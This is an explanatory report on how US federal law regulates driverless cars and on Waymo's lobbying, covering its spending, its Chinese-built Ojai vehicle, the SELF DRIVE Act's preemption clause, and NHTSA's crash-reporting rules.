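# Waymo's federal policy positions and lobbying on autonomous vehicle law

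## How does Washington regulate driverless cars, and how does Waymo lobby there?

Waymo is Alphabet's driverless-car company. It began in 2009 as a research project inside Google and now runs a paid driverless taxi service in a growing number of American cities. Its commercial fleet passed 4,000 vehicles on September 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026). Each car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task while engaged. Waymo's ADS is Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, so it needs no human driver within set areas and conditions.

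The United States has no national law written for driverless cars. It regulates them under a division of labor developed for cars with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets vehicle safety standards and orders recalls of defective vehicles. States license drivers, register cars, write the traffic code and decide who may operate what on their roads. This division was clear when the car and the driver were separate, but an automated driving system (ADS) falls under both NHTSA and state authority because it is both vehicle equipment and the driver.

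In practice, state and local governments hold most of the power to keep driverless cars off the road. California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways on safety grounds in November 2026 (Leggett, 2026, *Waymo hits a freeways safety ban in California*). A California bill, SB 1246, would set statewide standards for the remote operation of autonomous vehicles and require closer communication with first responders, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, from the senator's office. In the District of Columbia, council members put off approving robotaxis while they waited for a city study due in the fall of 2022. Waymo was still testing there with a human in the car in February 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

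The federal side works quite differently. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are NHTSA's design and performance rules for things like brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. NHTSA does not approve a car against them before it goes on sale. The maker does its own testing or analysis, attaches a label certifying that the car meets every standard that applies, and starts selling. The agency comes in afterwards: it buys cars and tests them, looks into complaints and crashes, and can order a recall. This is self-certification. (European regulators do it the other way round and approve a type of vehicle before the first sale.)

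None of these standards measures how well a car drives itself. The Jaguar I-Pace, for years the main car in Waymo's fleet, has a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and Jaguar certifies it as an ordinary production car. Waymo then adds sensors and computers. As long as these leave the required equipment in working order, the car still complies, and Waymo can send it out with no one inside even though no federal official has evaluated the driving software. Federal scrutiny comes later, if something goes wrong. For example, the government opened an investigation after Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, and the issue came up again at the Senate hearing described in SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*.

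A company that wants to leave out manual controls, such as a steering wheel and pedals, has a harder time because some of the standards assume that those controls exist. It can ask NHTSA for a Part 555 exemption, which temporarily allows it to sell or operate a limited number of vehicles that do not meet some FMVSS. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed one before it could charge fares in a car designed without a driver's seat. *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides* (Walford, 2026) reported that Zoox got the exemption in July 2026, the first for commercial service in a purpose-built robotaxi. By then, Waymo had been charging fares for years in cars with steering wheels.

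NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and since amended, requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It does not require companies to get permission to operate.

Under preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state or local law. The existing vehicle safety statute already prevents states from setting a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that an FMVSS covers. But no FMVSS covers the driving behavior of software, so state rules on it conflict with little federal law. Only Congress or a new federal standard could change that. One pending House bill, H.R. 4661, would override state laws that require a driver in commercial vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026). The main House bill for passenger cars is the SELF DRIVE Act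 of 2026.

### Lobbying in the disclosure filings

Waymo wants Congress to act, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes part of its lobbying public. Under the act, a company with its own lobbyists must report every quarter how much it spent, which issues it raised and which offices it contacted. Outside firms file separately and report their fees as income. The company's own expense figure is supposed to include those fees, so adding the two would count them twice. The table below therefore uses only Waymo's own filings, as the disclosure-tracking site Legilist records them.

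| Period | President | Waymo's federal lobbying expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, October to December only | Biden | $420,000 |
| 2024 | Biden | $1,740,000 |
| 2025 | Trump (from January 20) | $2,220,000 |
| 2026, January to March only | Trump | $930,000 |

Waymo's lobbying spending rose 28% from 2024 to 2025. It stayed at $520,000 a quarter for the first three quarters of 2025, under a new president, then rose to $660,000 in the fourth quarter and $930,000 in the first quarter of 2026, 79% more than a year earlier. This timing fits the calendar of Congress better than the change of administration. In early 2026, committees were drafting the surface transportation reauthorization, the multi-year highway and transit bill to which Waymo and its allies want to attach a national autonomous vehicle law. Bloomberg Government reported in February that the industry as a whole was increasing its lobbying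 because of the bill.

The sums are small for a company that, as Axios noted the same month, was drawing on $16 billion of new capital. Waymo's thirty federal filings total $10.48 million, just over half of it since October 2023. Uber reported spending about as much, $10.3 million, on lobbying New York State officials in the first six months of 2026, according to Streetsblog (2026), though $9.1 million of that went to a group campaigning on car insurance.

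The federal totals exclude Waymo's considerable lobbying of state and city governments, which can keep its cars off the road. It lobbied New York State in 2026. In San Francisco, it reported spending $90,605 on lobbying in 2025, down from $129,659 the year before, even though its recorded contacts with officials increased. Mission Local (2026) attributed the difference to a shift from outside lobbyists to cheaper in-house staff.

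Waymo's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March lists five in-house lobbyists: Justin Kintz, who signed the report, Stefania Yanachkov, Nicolette Glisson, Tiffany Moore and Larry Calhoun. Moore was legislative director to Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, and later an assistant US trade representative. Calhoun ran the offices of two Republican members of the House and then worked for Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative. Legilist also lists two lobbyists from earlier teams: David Quinalty, once policy director on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles vehicle safety, and Michael Hayes, a former aide to the Democratic congressman Peter DeFazio.

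Two of the five people on Waymo's lobbying team are former trade officials, which is a lot for a taxi company. The issues Waymo reported lobbying on help explain this. They include "connected vehicle technology" and "global supply chains", as well as vehicle safety, regulation, accessibility and data privacy. Its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, NHTSA, the Department of Transportation, the US Trade Representative, the Labor Department, the Federal Communications Commission and three White House offices. Older disclosures that ProPublica collected also include the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks, but the 2026 list does not. Waymo shelved its trucking program in 2023.

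Three outside firms have recently worked on Waymo's account. Holland & Knight handled a broad range of issues. Its filing for July to September 2025 reported $80,000 and listed NHTSA regulation, electric vehicle charging, tariffs and the Commerce Department's rules on connected cars (Holland & Knight, 2025). The next quarter's filing, evidently from the same firm, omits the Commerce rules and adds a bill on access for disabled riders (congress.wiki, *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, 2026). McLarty Inbound worked on trade, for $230,000 over five filings up to January 2026, according to congress.wiki.

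Greenberg Traurig registered to lobby for Waymo effective May 1, 2026, with four people on the account. Congress.wiki lists two of them, Joel Roberson and Matthew Satterley, among Waymo's lobbyists at Holland & Knight, and its most recent entry for that firm has a code that appears to mark a termination in the second quarter of 2026. Legis1, a congressional news service, took the new registration as a sign that Waymo was investing more in its federal presence, but it seems more likely that the lobbyists changed firms and took Waymo with them.

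Waymo also lobbies through the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), a trade group for developers. Google, Ford, Uber, Lyft and Volvo Cars founded it in 2016 as the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets. Its members include driverless truck companies as well as robotaxi companies, so its agenda is wider than Waymo's. The bill on drivers in commercial vehicles, for example, matters far more to the truck companies. AVIA's statements are therefore good evidence of what the industry could agree on, but weaker evidence of what Waymo would ask for by itself. AVIA, Waymo and Tesla each sent a witness to the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on February 4, 2026. AVIA has also given an "AV Champion" award to the committee's chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, as Legis1 noted.

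### The Geely-built car and the race with China

The trade entries in the filings relate to the Ojai, a four-seat minivan that Waymo developed with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. The two companies announced the robotaxi project in 2021. On May 28, 2026, Waymo said it would open the Ojai to selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported. Denver and San Diego followed in September and were the first cities to get only Ojais. Zeekr builds the base vehicle in China, and Waymo installs the driving system in Arizona.

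Price is a large part of the appeal. Axios cited an estimate that a base vehicle costing $38,000 comes to about $78,000 after tariffs, plus roughly $20,000 for Waymo's equipment. Even with the tariffs, the total is well below estimates for the Jaguar.

The legal difficulty comes from a Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that exchange data with outside networks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The bureau was concerned that software or radio hardware from China or Russia could leak data about drivers and infrastructure, or let someone interfere with the car from abroad. The rule took effect in March 2025, under Trump. Its software restrictions, which cover automated driving software, begin with model year 2027, and most of its hardware restrictions begin with model year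 2030.

Waymo says that the Ojai complies because Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle, while Waymo installs its own driving and communications technology. This argument is plausible under the rule, though the rule can be strict. Polestar, another brand affiliated with Geely, cannot sell cars in the United States after 2026, according to *Upcoming Senate Vote Would Make Already Banned Chinese Vehicles Even More Banned* (Kalmowitz, 2026). The difference is probably that Polestar sells finished, connected cars under its own name, whereas Zeekr sells a basic vehicle to Waymo, an American company, which then adds the connectivity.

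Waymo says that it complies with the Commerce rule, and it also supports the rule. At the February 2026 hearing its chief safety officer, Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, told senators that the company backs the rule and its ban on Chinese driving software. He tied this to the case for a national law, arguing that the United States is in a race with Chinese developers, who have heavy state support and run the largest fleets in the world after Waymo's. If Congress does not write a national framework, he argued, Chinese companies will end up setting the technical standards for everyone else. The testimony offers little evidence for that prediction. Chinese companies could win in Europe or the Gulf on price whatever Congress does about American state law. Waymo also gives up nothing by supporting the rule, since the ban shuts its strongest foreign rivals out of its home market and does not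 affect its own supply of Chinese minivans.

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, questioned Peña about that gap. Peña had spoken of a race with China, he said, "but it seems like you're getting in bed with China". According to Carscoops, Moreno suggested that Waymo might be getting around the connected vehicle rule, and he called it "completely ridiculous" that importing cars from a Chinese company would create American jobs. Peña replied that the Zeekr vehicles arrive with "no connectivity", that all the autonomous equipment is installed in the United States, and that a global supply chain lets Waymo grow faster. Waymo has also said that the vehicles were designed in Sweden.

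Peña's reply answers the security objection fairly well, because a car that cannot transmit anything when it leaves the factory is a poor spying device, provided that Waymo's own electronics are not compromised. It does much less to answer the industrial objection, which Senator Moreno pressed hardest. His office's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of his bill from April, makes both objections. It names Geely as a company that might send data to Beijing, and it accuses subsidized Chinese carmakers of crushing local industries, a charge that installing American software does not answer.

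At the same hearing, Peña confirmed that some of the staff who give Waymo's cars remote guidance work in the Philippines, but said that they advise the cars and never drive them. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the arrangement "completely unacceptable".

Congress has since moved toward banning the vehicle as well as the software. On May 21, 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48 to 1 to approve the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which includes a bipartisan ban on Chinese vehicles. Legis1 reported that the one vote against was over the right to repair cars, so no committee member opposed the bill to protect Waymo's Ojai. Waymo's whole argument that it complies with the Commerce rule depends on separating the car from the technology inside it, and that distinction would not help if the car itself were banned.

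The effect of such a ban would depend on its wording, and the clearest guide is a separate bill with the same aim, Moreno's Connected Vehicle Security Act. The version that the Senate Commerce Committee advanced in July would also shut out manufacturers more than 15% Chinese-owned. Li (2026), in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, reported that Cruz thought it needed narrowing before it could become law. Its House and Senate sponsors announced a deal in early December, described in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The latest House text would, from January 1, 2027, bar the entities it covers from making, importing or selling vehicles "primarily designed or manufactured" in China or by a foreign entity of concern, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle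 Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). A car designed in Sweden but manufactured in China would still meet that description. The penalty is the greater of $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction.

Cars already in the country may be less exposed to a ban. Waymo operates its robotaxis rather than selling them, so a ban on imports and sales would not obviously stop it from running the ones it has. Axios cited a forecast that Waymo would import 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026, just before the date in the House text. But the summary from Moreno's office also lists "integration" among the things the bill prohibits, which fairly describes what Waymo does to each Ojai in Arizona.

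Waymo has not fought the ban in public. A spokesperson told Axios in September that the company supports the "broader aims" of the bill's authors and intends to comply with any protections Congress passes. Waymo could turn to the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which is built in Georgia and which it was already testing as a robotaxi, and future Zeekr production could go to cities overseas. The House may take up the Connected Vehicle Security Act in the week of December 7, 2026, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill would then still have to pass the full Senate and be signed by the president. Stumpf pointed out in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the president has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America.

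## What national law does Waymo want, and would it override the states?

Waymo asked for a national law at the Senate hearing on February 4, 2026. In his written testimony, Peña asked Congress to require every manufacturer to document a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He also asked it to set up a national repository of crash and mileage data, change the FMVSS so that they no longer require manual controls in vehicles meant only to drive themselves, and pass the AV Accessibility Act, a separate bill on access for disabled riders. He wanted the current Congress to pass all this as part of the surface transportation reauthorization.

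### What a safety case is, and what a law would add

In a safety case, a company starts with a claim, such as that its cars can carry passengers around Phoenix at night without unreasonable risk. It breaks this into smaller claims (the car detects pedestrians in the dark, it stops safely if a computer fails), explains why together they establish the main claim, and supports each with test results and analysis. A skeptical reader can then challenge any step in the argument. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and railways have long used this method.

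Waymo already has a safety case. Its staff evaluate the driving system by twelve methods, each with its own acceptance criteria. Some are standard engineering practice, such as risk management, and Waymo developed others. The people in charge of the methods report to a steering committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to the Waymo Safety Board. The board consists of one of the two chief executives, the chief product officer and Peña, and it makes the final decision on software updates, fleet growth and new service areas. Waymo uses the safety case to test the assumptions behind this work and the quality of the evidence.

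Everyone in that chain works for Waymo, and Waymo sets the criteria. The outside check that Peña cited is an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, which found that the safety case program follows an international standard, ISO 15026, and an industry group's best practices. The audit supports the way Waymo builds its argument, but it is weaker evidence that the cars are safe. For that, Peña relied on Waymo's own comparisons, in which its cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers over the same mileage. The process also has gaps, since the Waymo cars that passed school buses in Austin, which Cruz asked Peña about, had gone through the same internal approval as the rest of the fleet.

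The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would bar manufacturers from selling an ADS, or introducing one into interstate commerce, without a safety case. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it the day after the hearing. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system can handle, the hazard analysis and the criteria for passing. It would also have to explain how the system meets a list of competencies, including responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, coming to a safe stop when something fails, and obeying state and local traffic law. NHTSA could demand to see the safety case and could seek civil penalties from a company that had none. By September 30, 2027, the agency would have to issue a safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS.

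The bill would not require anyone to approve the safety case. The law firm Sidley wrote in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that under the January draft, the manufacturer would certify its own safety case, as it does its brakes. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the requirements "problematic" because companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to NHTSA. The industry favors this approach, and in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), AVIA's chief executive asked that companies be required to provide the safety case "upon request". He noted that NHTSA would keep its powers to investigate, demand records and pursue defects.

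That answer depends on NHTSA knowing what to ask for and how to judge what it receives. By law, a federal safety standard must use objective terms, but Sidley observed that the competencies rely on words like "appropriately" and "sufficient", so a company and the agency could read the same safety case and disagree in good faith about whether it passes. The duty would add little work for Waymo, which has already done what it requires, whereas a newer competitor would have to start from nothing. Peña made a similar point when he argued that a high national standard would keep "bad actors" from damaging public trust.

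### Would the law override the states?

Peña complained in his testimony of "a fragmented landscape of state regulations" that creates uncertainty, slows investment and gives people unequal access to the technology. He never used the word "preempt" or named a state rule that he wanted Congress to strike down. He also did not mention the SELF DRIVE Act, although a draft with a preemption clause had been public for weeks. Waymo's position on state law therefore has to be partly inferred. A national law seems unlikely to end the fragmentation if every state can keep its own rules.

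AVIA was more explicit about how to divide federal and state roles. Twenty-six states have laws allowing the deployment of autonomous vehicles, and Farrah praised them. He argued that only the federal government can set uniform rules for a vehicle's design, construction and performance, and that a federal law limited to those rules would complement what the states do. He also said the SELF DRIVE Act contains many of AVIA's priorities.

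The bill would bar state and local governments from requiring manufacturers to report crashes that the national repository covers. It would also bar them from prohibiting, "in whole or in part," a manufacturer that has developed a safety case from making, selling or importing an ADS or a vehicle equipped with one, or from introducing either into interstate commerce. States could still regulate matters including traffic, vehicle registration, safety inspections, congestion management, insurance and general consumer protection. People hurt in a crash could still sue under common law.

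Suppose a state requires a permit for driverless taxis and a human driver in each, and its largest city bans them. Waymo has a safety case and sends a car into the city anyway, and the car runs a red light.

The bill expressly preserves traffic laws, so states could still issue tickets. Each state would decide whether to give police a practical way to ticket a car with nobody in it.

The city ban is a much harder case. Every verb in the clause describes getting a vehicle onto the market, and Waymo does not sell cars. The city's lawyers would say that a ban on using certain streets does not stop anyone from making, selling or importing anything. Waymo's lawyers would answer that a robotaxi that may not carry passengers is prohibited "in part". They could also point to another section of the bill, which lets NHTSA authorize paid rides in test vehicles that do not meet the FMVSS. That section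 makes an exception to the federal ban on introducing such vehicles into commerce, which suggests that the drafters considered running a taxi service a form of introduction. Waymo probably has the stronger argument, but the city's is respectable.

The duty to carry a human driver looks the most vulnerable, since the purpose of a Level 4 system is to drive without one. The state's best defense would be that the duty is a traffic law. The AV Accessibility Act would not settle the matter. As Farrah described it, the act would stop states from using driver licensing to keep disabled or unlicensed people from riding as passengers, but would not address a rule that Waymo must put an employee behind the wheel. The act does show that one of Peña's four requests would itself restrict state power.

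The bill might or might not override the permit, depending on the permit's conditions. Sidley thought that the bill would cut the existing patchwork "to tatters", but it also saw room for states to regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating license. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee handling the bill, drafted a rewrite dated February 8, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). It would also preserve state authority over the operation of vehicles where that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. This wording would protect a permit that depends on fees and proof of insurance, but not one that requires the company to prove how well its cars drive. Nor would it protect the city's ban if the city justifies it on safety grounds, so a city determined to limit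 robotaxis would do better to call the measure congestion management.

"Complement" is therefore a fair description of the bill's effect on tickets, insurance and registration, but not of its effect on a state that wants to keep autonomous vehicles off its roads. AVIA's requests go further for trucks. Farrah asked Congress to state expressly that a Level 4 truck in interstate commerce may run with no human on board, which would override any state law that requires one.

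### Why the first attempt failed

Congress tried to pass a national autonomous vehicle law during Trump's first term. Latta introduced the original SELF DRIVE Act in July 2017, and the House passed it unanimously. It would have preempted state and local policies that placed "unreasonable restrictions" on autonomous vehicles. The Senate's counterpart, the AV START Act, also cleared the Commerce Committee unanimously but never reached the floor. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* attributes much of the difficulty in passing a law to the preemption language, which worried cities, safety groups and trial lawyers.

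Senators had already amended AV START so that preemption depended on a manufacturer submitting a safety evaluation report to NHTSA. The 2026 bill sets a similar condition, but requires the company to have the report ready rather than submit it. Dianne Feinstein of California led the opposition to AV START, with Markey and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut among her allies. Trial lawyers objected to binding arbitration, cyclists and pedestrians wanted more protection, and Democrats refused to accept any provisions on trucks. A revised draft in December 2018 clarified preemption and legal liability, but the main opponents kept opposing it. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to year-end spending legislation, but the Senate passed its stopgap spending bill without it. Latta tried again in June 2021, under Biden, but that bill never got out of committee.

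In 2018 no company ran a commercial driverless service, so both sides argued from forecasts. Now both can cite actual operations. Waymo can point to its safety record, and opponents can reply that Waymo built that record, and expanded to six metropolitan areas by the time of the hearing, without a federal law on autonomous vehicles.

### The objections and the industry's replies

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, made the fullest case against preemption at the February hearing. He believes in the technology and would not advise any city to ban it. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he argued that preemption might produce years of litigation instead of certainty. He told senators that he had read many draft preemption clauses and had never found one whose effect was clear to him. The four rules above support his point,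 at least for this bill. He also pointed out that states, not NHTSA, can order an unsafe car or driver off the road, and that Waymo has done well under both California's strict rules and Texas's loose ones. He compared letting communities set limits to having a safety valve on a boiler.

Replying for the industry, Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, told Cruz that the patchwork creates a lot of uncertainty. Farrah assured Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that states and cities would still have a role. On enforcement, AVIA again answers that NHTSA would keep all its powers. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the agency had lost a quarter of its employees in the past year, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. With fewer staff, NHTSA is a weak substitute for state regulators who can act the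 same day.

Smith also worried about the safety case itself. He called safety "a marriage, not a wedding", and wanted a safety case to be a living document that outsiders question and the company keeps updating. The House bill would partly achieve this by requiring a new safety case for each version of the ADS. Bilirakis's rewrite, however, lists work after launch only as something a safety case "may include", such as monitoring cars in service and learning from near misses.

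Transport unions object mainly over jobs. Cantwell relayed the Teamsters' concern about truck drivers, and Bloomberg Government reported in *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) that AVIA had pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act despite union resistance. Farrah answered that anyone driving a truck today will be able to retire as a truck driver. He also cited a federally funded study that found automated trucking would add up to 35,000 jobs a year.

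None of this does much for taxi drivers, Waymo's competitors. Peña acknowledged that transportation careers "will shift", and cited an estimate of 190 jobs in making and servicing every 1,000 vehicles. A thousand ordinary taxis need a thousand drivers on every full shift, as well as people to build and repair the cars. On these numbers, Waymo's vehicles support fewer jobs than ordinary taxis, so its case has to rest on safety and access.

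Cities complain that they bear burdens they cannot control. Smith described local officials sending companies maps of schools and notices of special events, and first responders waking sleeping passengers and moving stuck cars by hand. Officials want realistic plans for a disaster that cuts off communications. A power outage in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in traffic. Schmitt raised the incident in February, and Peña replied that Waymo was updating its software and procedures for regional outages.

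By July the city was taking new complaints about July 4 traffic jams to Washington, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. That month Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, proposed an emergency-response bill in the House. AVIA had told the Senate in February that it supports requiring companies to have plans for dealing with first responders, so the industry has little reason to oppose the general idea. The harder question for Waymo is whether a city could still act on its own when a plan fails.

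### Where the bills stand

The SELF DRIVE Act began 2026 with a sponsor from each party, Latta and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee advanced the bill on February 10 by 12 votes to 11. She voted no, though she predicted that a bipartisan law would come eventually. Smart Cities Dive traced the opposition to preemption and to crash-reporting rules that some members thought too weak. The action record in FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) shows that this was a subcommittee vote, but some coverage, including Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, wrongly described it as a vote of the full committee.

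On May 21, the full committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act but left the SELF DRIVE Act off its agenda. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the approved act contains no major provisions on autonomous vehicles, and that committee leaders still meant to get the SELF DRIVE Act into the final transportation package. Peters, Fischer and Little work at Holland & Knight, a firm that has lobbied for Waymo.

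On May 22 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion reauthorization, but the full House had not passed it. The bill's chapter on autonomous vehicles covers only commercial ones such as trucks and buses, so it would not apply to Waymo's taxis, but it shows what Democrats will vote for. Companies would need a safety case demonstrating that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver, a more definite test than Latta's "unreasonable risk". School buses and trucks with hazardous cargo would have to carry a human operator. Remote drivers, and remote assistants who perform part of the driving task, would have to be in the United States. Waymo says that its staff in the Philippines never drive. If it won that argument, it might escape a similar rule for taxis.

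The Trump administration has been more direct than Waymo about overriding state law. On July 22, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote to Senate leaders asking for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority", in which manufacturers could deploy autonomous vehicles under federal oversight. He asked for the program even if Congress passed only a short-term extension (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). Duffy also asked Congress to require NHTSA to set minimum performance standards for automated driving, while the SELF DRIVE Act would only have the agency recommend possible standards within four years.

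Congress passed a short-term extension of the old law, which was due to expire on September 30. The Senate's highway bill was running late because several committees share jurisdiction over it, as senators explained in Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). The Senate voted 90 to 6 on August 8 to extend existing programs through December 11, 2026, and the House agreed by 370 to 48 on September 1, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) from APTA, the public transit industry's association. The extension pushed the argument over the larger bill into the session after the midterm elections.

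By June, Peters and colleagues had heard that the Senate Commerce Committee was working on a bill for both trucks and passenger cars, but the committee does not appear to have published one. Cruz wants autonomous vehicles in the reauthorization, while Cantwell wants to deal with them separately. Waymo is very unlikely to get its national law from this Congress, because the extension is about to run out, the full House committee has not voted on the SELF DRIVE Act, and there is no Senate text. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapse, and Latta would have to reintroduce his.

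## What has Waymo said about mandatory federal crash reporting?

Waymo has said little in public about the federal crash-reporting rules that already apply to it. Its clearest statement came in February 2026, when Peña asked the Senate for a national repository of crash and mileage data, which Congress has not yet created. NHTSA set the existing rules in its Standing General Order, which it issued on June 29, 2021, under Biden and has amended three times, most recently under Trump.

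Before the order, NHTSA often heard about such crashes late or not at all. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2021) explained that manufacturers filed quarterly reports on deaths and injuries only when someone alleged a defect, and that the reports did not identify which vehicles had automated driving. Companies that only operated driverless cars did not have to file.

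### Which crashes companies report, and how fast

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it, not individual car owners. It named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Some, like Waymo, develop or run vehicles with an ADS. Others sell cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a human driver to pay attention throughout.

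A crash is reportable if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact to the end of the crash. The 30 seconds allow for cases where control passes between the software and a human just before a collision. The deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which can come from the vehicle itself, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even allegations it has not verified.

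The table compares the original order's duties for vehicles with an ADS to those in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Situation | Original order (2021) | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip, airbag deployment, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Report within one day, update on day ten | Report within five days |
| Any other crash with damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | Same |
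| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle was alone or did the hitting | Report by the 15th of the next month | Same |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each one reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| A month with nothing to report | File a form saying so | No form |

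A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reported that the order's first amendment, in August 2021, moved filing to an online portal but did not change the substance. That December, NHTSA said it would allow five days instead of one to report crashes in which the only serious feature was an airbag deployment or a tow-away. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on May 15, 2023, but only the third amendment ended one-day reports entirely. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only trigger, but kept the tow-away rule for vehicles like Waymo's.

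Federal agencies need clearance from the White House budget office to collect information from companies. In March 2026, NHTSA began seeking a three-year renewal of its clearance for the crash-reporting order, leaving the order's requirements unchanged. The order itself runs until April 2028 regardless of the renewal, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three entries: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system is built to handle), and the written narrative. They must send NHTSA a justification and, in the narrative, bracket the words they want withheld. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency also removes personal information, including the day of the crash and the last six digits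 of the vehicle identification number.

### A merging SUV in Los Angeles

A minor collision from 2025 shows how these rules work. *Report 30270-10337*, on the tracking site Platform Aeronaut, reproduces Waymo's account. A driverless Waymo Jaguar had stopped in a line of traffic in the left lane. As the SUV behind it began to merge right, the SUV's front corner hit the Jaguar's rear passenger side, damaging both vehicles. Waymo filed a monthly report, then a second version in May 2025 to add an allegation of minor injury.

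The public version omits the street names, the day and a passage near the start marked as possibly confidential, which makes the exact location hard to find. It leaves intact the description of the collision and the entry confirming that the car was within its operational design domain.

The crash is dated March 2025 in the date field but May in the narrative. March is almost certainly right, because Waymo first reported the crash on April 15, which was the deadline for a monthly report on a crash it learned of in March. Waymo probably introduced the wrong month when it prepared the May update.

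Under the third amendment, Waymo might not have to report this crash. An allegation of minor injury does not trigger a five-day report unless someone goes to a hospital. Because the crash involved another vehicle and the Waymo car did not strike it, the duty to report would depend on whether Waymo reasonably expected the damage to exceed $1,000. The report gives no damage estimate, but repairs to two vehicles, one with expensive sensors, could easily cost more than that.

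The change to the update requirement is a clearer case. Companies now have to update only their five-day reports, so Waymo would no longer have to tell NHTSA about a minor injury claim that arrived weeks after a monthly report. This saves little work and leaves out information that could matter to anyone counting injuries.

Waymo still reports crashes in which another driver hits its stationary cars. In September 2026 a passenger car rear-ended a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Atlanta, and a passenger in the Waymo car alleged a moderate injury. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the monthly report Waymo filed.

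### Who asked for lighter reporting

No filing by Waymo on the order has come to light. NHTSA received fourteen comments in 2021 when it proposed to extend the order. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2021) attributes objections to Aurora, Tesla and several trade groups but does not name every commenter. NHTSA received another fourteen comments in the spring of 2026 and named every commenter. They included two state transportation departments, a carmakers' trade group, Consumer Reports and two individuals, but not Waymo or AVIA. Waymo could still have commented to the White House budget office, which accepted further comments until June 25, 2026. The complaints below come from trade groups and other companies, not from Waymo.

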